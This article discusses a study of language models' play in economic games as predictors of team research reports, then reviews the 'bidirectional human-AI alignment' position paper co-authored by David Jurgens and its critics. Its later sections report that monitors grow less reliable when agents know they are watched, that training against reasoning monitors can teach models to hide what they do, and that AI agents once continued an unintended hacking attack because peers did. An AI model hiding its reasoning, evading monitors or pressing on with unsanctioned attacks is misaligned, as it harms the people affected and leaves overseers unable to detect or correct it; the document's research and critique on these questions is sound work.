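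| Common pool with sanctions | The same, when players can pay to punish members of their group | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Collective risk | Amount given toward a target that protects everyone's savings | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| O-Ring | Amount withdrawn to improve one's own work | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Public goods | Amount given to a fund for one's own group | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

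Kumar and colleagues' table does not support the claim in their abstract that models that coordinate well and invest in team production produce better reports on all three outcomes. Weakest-link effort, their main measure of coordination, is associated with higher accuracy but lower quality and completeness. Giving more to one's group in the public goods game is associated with lower accuracy and completeness.

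O-Ring withdrawal is the most consistent predictor, since higher withdrawal goes with worse results on all three outcomes. But players in this game invest by withdrawing units, so the result seems to contradict the abstract. It would make sense if most models withdraw more than they need, and the researchers' results section does describe the effect as conserving resources. Their conclusion, however, refers to models that "withdraw from joint processes", as if a high number meant dropping out, when a player drops out by withdrawing nothing. A single slope also can't show the difference between a rise from 3 to 6, which rescues the project, and one from 6 to 9, which wastes units.

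The two common-pool games have large and opposite effects on quality, +0.651 and −0.520. Kumar and colleagues see this as a sign that a model's response to the threat of punishment is what matters. The opposite effects could also be an artifact of the regression. The two games measure nearly the same behavior, and a regression can give two closely related predictors large coefficients that mostly cancel out. A model that takes one standard deviation more in both games has a predicted quality score only 0.131 higher.

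The number of projects also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The regression has 3,473 observations, one for each combination of a model and a set of conditions, but each model has only one profile. The six game measures therefore vary only between 41 models, and the regression has to separate their effects from those of five other characteristics of the same models. Reports by the same model are probably similar for reasons that neither the games nor the benchmarks capture. The usual remedy is to give each model its own baseline in the regression. Kumar and colleagues did this when they analyzed the games, but not when they predicted the science results, so their margins of error are probably too narrow.

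In an appendix, the researchers also check whether the science results could have leaked into the estimates of how models play. In that check, the O-Ring effects stay negative on all three outcomes, but the link between weakest-link effort and completeness could be zero. The researchers claim only an association and acknowledge that some unmeasured ability could drive results in both the games and the reports.

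They propose the games as a quick way to screen models before putting them to work in teams. One pass through all six games took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for a single science project, and about 20 passes give a stable profile. Researchers could test this screening by fitting the regression to 40 of the models, predicting the results of the one left out, and repeating this for each model.

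## The case for two-way alignment and his public positions

Jurgens's main contribution to the debate on AI alignment concerns both AI models and the people who use them. In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) argue that alignment requires both fitting AI to human values and helping people understand, criticize, work with and adapt to AI. They call this "bidirectional human-AI alignment". Hua Shen led the project from Jurgens's lab. Jurgens is the last of the paper's 24 authors and one of three leading advisors, with Meredith Ringel Morris of Google DeepMind and Paul Resnick of Michigan.

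The paper first appeared in June 2024 as a literature review. The current version, *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025), is in the position paper track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and its title begins with the word "Position". It draws on the same review, but the argument in its abstract starts with a demand that researchers state explicitly what they mean by "alignment". The abstract also uses the phrase aligning humans "with" AI, where the 2024 abstract had "to". The conference lists 21 authors, who do not include Ziqiao Ma, Sushrita Rakshit and Rada Mihalcea, all listed on the 2024 version.

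### How 34,213 papers became 411

Shen and colleagues started with 34,213 publications dated January 2019 to January 2024, nearly all from conferences in NLP, machine learning and human-computer interaction (HCI). A keyword search of titles and abstracts narrowed these to 2,136. The researchers then kept the 411 papers that could help answer at least one of six questions, such as how to model human values or how to design interfaces for working with AI. Shen read all 411, twelve colleagues divided them up for a second reading, and the group built its framework from the notes.

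In a final pass, two authors independently marked which parts of the framework each paper covered, and they agreed 78 percent of the time. This figure is not corrected for chance agreement, unlike Krippendorff's alpha, which Jurgens used in his own work on annotators. Two coders who each ticked a topic at random for one paper in ten would agree on 82 percent of the papers, mostly because both had left the topic blank. The counts of papers per topic can therefore show large gaps, but small differences between topics mean little.

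The researchers also limited their search mainly to text and to English, and left out workshop papers and studies with no interaction between people and AI. They acknowledge that psychology, cognitive science and the social study of technology also bear on alignment. Their finding that AI's effects on social relationships and society remain largely unexplored therefore applies to computing conferences, since economists and education researchers mostly publish elsewhere.

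The corpus also ends little more than a year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so it covers only a short period of research on chatbots in mass use and includes almost none on agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in which AI agents recognized that nobody had intended the attack but continued it. One agent's stated reason was that its peers were doing the same. A framework built around people's interactions with AI is less useful for problems that start between agents.

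### Why a fixed target may not work

Researchers often divide alignment into outer alignment, which means specifying the right purpose for a system, and inner alignment, which means making sure the system learns that purpose. Both definitions treat human values as fixed. Shen and colleagues object that these values change, partly because of AI, and that some failures appear only once people use a system.

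For the first claim, they cite a study in which AI assistance changed how people wrote, how well they wrote and how they saw writing. This is good evidence of a change in habits but weaker evidence of a change in values, because a person can use AI to write first drafts and still value originality as much as before. For the second claim, they cite an earlier experiment by Shen and a colleague, in which certain explanations of an AI's decisions did not help people find the AI's errors, though developers and researchers had considered those explanations effective.

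Großmann makes the stronger version of the argument. He uses the term "performative target shift" for cases where an AI system influences the values by which people will later judge it. For instance, widespread use of AI might gradually make people more willing to let it act for them. A system that oversteps by today's standards could then be acceptable in five years without having changed.

This creates a difficulty for anyone who wants AI to keep up with human values. A system can match its users' values by learning them or by changing them, and measuring agreement alone doesn't show which happened. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), another literature review, lists among the risks that people will drift from their own ideals through contact with AI. Shen and colleagues recommend continuous updates and attempts to forecast how values will evolve, but a forecast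 doesn't settle whether an AI should help bring about the changes it predicts.

### Two directions and four questions

The framework sorts research into the two directions, with two questions in each. The table's last column lists the topics Shen and colleagues consider underexplored.

| Direction | Question | Typical research | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI to humans | Which values matter, and how do people specify them? | Ratings, rankings, written principles, conversation | Indirect signals, such as the options a user discards; simulated feedback |
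| AI to humans | How can developers build these values into AI? | Training data, learning from feedback, prompts, benchmarks | Adjusting a model while people use it; evaluation that involves people |
| Humans to AI | How can people learn to perceive, explain and critique AI? | Explanations of AI decisions, studies of trust | Teaching people about AI; auditing AI for a range of values |
| Humans to AI | How do people and society change their behavior? | AI assistants, tutors and partners; regulation | Working with AI that equals or surpasses people; effects on society |

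An AI writing assistant is an example of how the two directions connect. To align the AI with humans, its developers have to find out what writers value, which might be accuracy or keeping their own voice. They can ask for ratings or look at the suggestions writers reject, then train the model accordingly and test it. Meanwhile, writers have to learn where the assistant tends to go wrong and when to overrule it, and researchers can track how their writing changes over months. The results matter for the next version, because someone who has stopped writing first drafts needs different help from someone who still writes them.

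Shen and colleagues also count people who are affected by a system without using it, such as the readers of text written with an AI writing assistant. In the social media experiment that Jurgens helped design, AI tools led people to write longer comments, but readers tended to rate the discussion lower. An assistant that adapts only to its user would not account for this effect on readers.

The shortage of research on simulated feedback is a gap that needs more caution than the table suggests. Such feedback is inexpensive, but Jurgens's later work found that models are poor stand-ins for chatbot users and that naming a person's demographic group in a prompt does not reliably improve predictions of that person's judgments. More simulated feedback could make a model look well aligned with people whom nobody has consulted.

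The same problem affects the best numerical support for mutual adaptation. In *Co-Alignment* (2025), an AI and a simulated human partner succeeded in 85.5 percent of attempts at a shared navigation task when both adapted to each other, against 70.3 percent when only the AI adapted. The experiment shows that two programs can coordinate better if both may change, but not whether a person would find the changes tolerable.

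The review also found that NLP and machine-learning researchers mostly collect ratings, rankings and text, and use them to train models. HCI researchers study a wider range of signals, including sketches and location, but mainly to understand people. Shen and colleagues want developers to use more of these signals, since much of what people want from a system emerges only as they work with it.

### Why values, and which ones

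Shen and colleagues follow the philosopher Iason Gabriel in comparing six possible goals for alignment. Suppose a job applicant tells a writing assistant to make a cover letter more impressive.

- **Instructions.** The assistant does what it is told, and may satisfy the request by inventing a degree.
- **Intentions.** It does what the applicant means, but the applicant may mean to deceive.
- **Preferences.** It goes by the applicant's behavior, which may show only a weakness for flattering sentences.
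- **Informed desires.** It does what the applicant would want if rational and well informed. Researchers then have to correct the behavior they observe, using their own idea of what is rational.
- **Interests.** It does what is best for the applicant. A lie that gets the job might qualify.
- **Values.** It does what people morally ought to do, as individuals or society define it. This rules out the invented degree even if the applicant wants it and would profit from it.

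Shen and colleagues choose values, but acknowledge that someone must still decide which values count and who selects them. They reject a single moral theory for everyone and propose combining the views of different groups fairly, using social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into collective decisions. Großmann considers a similar proposal by Gabriel and a co-author more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but he points out that it replaces the problem of finding the right values with the problem of defining a fair process.

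Shen and colleagues adapted their list of values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which has four broad types: openness to change, self-enhancement, conservation (which covers security, tradition and conformity) and self-transcendence (concern for others and for nature). Schwartz developed the theory for people, so the researchers added a fifth type for what people want from AI tools. It consists of usability and human-likeness, with transparency, autonomy and awareness grouped under human-likeness. This grouping is odd, since a tool can be transparent without resembling a person. The full list has 69 example values. Those that no paper in the corpus examined include loyalty, humility and protecting the environment.

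Which values count as unstudied depends partly on labeling. The list marks health as unstudied, although the review's text cites work on mental health as an example of research on conservation values. A lack of research on a value also doesn't necessarily mean that developers should build it into an AI. The list includes social power and self-indulgence because some people pursue them, and that alone doesn't justify giving them to an AI.

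When Shen and colleagues choose their goal, they use "values" to mean what people morally ought to do, but Schwartz's theory describes what people find important, including wealth and authority over others. A survey can establish what people find important, but not what they ought to do. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) distinguish three concepts that alignment papers often conflate: values are broad priorities, norms are expectations about conduct in a particular setting, and morals are judgments of right and wrong. For example, "equality" is a value and "disclose your sources" is a norm. Developers need norms as well as values, because Schwartz's values are usually too abstract to link directly to behavior, as *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) notes.

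### Advanced AI

Most of the review concerns systems that people can still check. For more capable systems, it discusses scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI on tasks too long or too hard for people to evaluate step by step. Shen and colleagues recommend corrigible systems, which people can easily stop and correct, with modular designs and robust override controls. They also want researchers to compare a model's answers with its internal activity, somewhat as a polygraph compares a person's answers with their pulse. On the human side, they propose training in simulated emergencies, dashboards that show what an AI is doing, and automatic monitors that flag unusual behavior.

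They present existential risk as other researchers' hypothesis, writing that some claim advanced AI will seek power over its environment once deployed, and that some therefore think badly aligned AI could threaten human existence. They cite language models that pursued money and influence in text-based games as early evidence of power-seeking.

The proposals for oversight assume that people can foresee problems and still be able to stop them. Großmann gives reasons to doubt that people can foresee them. Researchers have proved that no general procedure can decide, for every sufficiently complex system, whether an action will cause harm. Others have found that monitors become less reliable when agents know they are being watched, and that training a model against a monitor of its written reasoning can teach it to hide what it is doing. The proof does not rule out useful monitors for particular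 systems, but the other findings are a direct problem for dashboards and alerts.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) challenges the second part. It argues that people will remain better off with AI than without it only if they have enough leverage over it or it is sufficiently aligned with them. Leverage comes from the AI's dependence on what people supply and from their ability to make it worse off when bargaining fails. Both disappear as AI grows more capable, and the relationship then lasts only while the AI stays aligned.

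If that is right, the two directions cannot remain equally important, as Shen and colleagues want them to be. People's skill at working with AI and correcting it would matter a great deal now but much less later, when nearly everything would depend on the AI's own values. The premise about leverage is a prediction, and people might keep control of the hardware for a long time. Still, the argument is a reason to use the human side to supplement AI alignment and never to replace it.

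### Who has to do the adapting

The definition of "aligning humans to AI" includes critique, and the research under this heading covers audits and regulation as well as user training. The phrase can still sound like a demand that people put up with whatever companies build, and that worry has some basis in the text. Shen and colleagues write that when an AI is not aligned with people, it is important to adjust people's confidence in it to fit its abilities and track record. This is sensible advice for users, but a company could also use it to avoid fixing its product.

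*User-Driven Value Alignment* (2024), a study of people who try to correct biased remarks by their AI companions, describes this danger. Leaving these corrections to users may let developers evade their own duty to reduce bias. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) builds on Shen's framework and accepts that alignment must be maintained through continuing interaction. It also draws on work that examines who has to notice and correct a misalignment.

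Suppose a writing assistant invents references. The developer could train it to stop, a university could require a tool that links every reference to its source, or teachers could show students how to check. All three count as alignment in Shen's framework, so a company that only taught its customers to check references could still say it was working on alignment. The framework needs a rule about who should act first. The obvious candidate is whoever can prevent the error with the least total effort, which here is the developer.

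User training is still worth having. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) argues that some users will want flattery even from a well-designed system, and that well-informed users will still encounter systems built to win short-term approval. This is a reason both to train users and to design systems well, and it doesn't excuse users or developers from doing their part.

### One word for several problems

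Shen and colleagues complain that researchers use "alignment" without saying what they mean, and later work supports this. Dönmez and Falenska examined 281 NLP papers on the social side of alignment, published between 2022 and August 2025. When annotators labeled each paper's target from its title and abstract, the most common label was "underspecified". But Shen and colleagues respond to this confusion by extending the term to education, job losses and copyright, which may add to it.

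Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) argue in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* that anyone who calls something aligned has to specify what is being aligned and to what. They find three main answers in the literature: AI that reliably does its task, AI that does not worsen social problems, and AI that does not try to take over. These goals can conflict. For example, making a model state fewer falsehoods helps with the first two, but someone worried about a takeover may object because it also makes the model more competent. Jha and colleagues mention bidirectional alignment as arguably a separate concept but do not analyze it further.

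The two directions of alignment have largely different goals, so success would look quite different in each. AI should take on human values, while people need accurate beliefs about what AI can do, the skill to use it and the power to refuse it. Nobody is asking them to adopt the AI's values. A researcher can measure how often an assistant invents references and, separately, whether students detect them, but an overall "alignment" score would hide which of the two had improved.

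The framework is more useful as an overview of the field than as a research goal. Machine-learning researchers can learn from it that work on trust and explanation exists, and HCI researchers can see where human feedback enters training. For describing an experiment, a narrower term such as "error detection" or "AI literacy" is usually more informative.

### What Jurgens has put his name to

According to the 2024 review's contribution statement, Resnick helped start the project and its agenda, and Morris helped develop the core argument. Jurgens advised throughout, including on milestones and content ideas, organized meetings to get feedback from outside audiences, and helped revise the text. He can fairly be said to support the general case for two-way alignment, especially since the 2025 version is openly a position paper, but any particular sentence may be someone else's. The 2024 review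 takes no position on how likely extinction is or on a pause in AI development, so it does not commit him to a view on either.

Jurgens also wrote "The Call for Socially Aware Language Technologies" with Diyi Yang, Dirk Hovy and Barbara Plank. His CV lists it as a 2025 article in the journal *Computational Linguistics*. Yang was also an advisor on Shen's review.

Shen has done more than Jurgens to turn two-way alignment into a research program. In April 2025 she and 14 others organized a workshop, *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, at ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference. The organizers included Yang and four other co-authors of the 2024 review, but not Jurgens.
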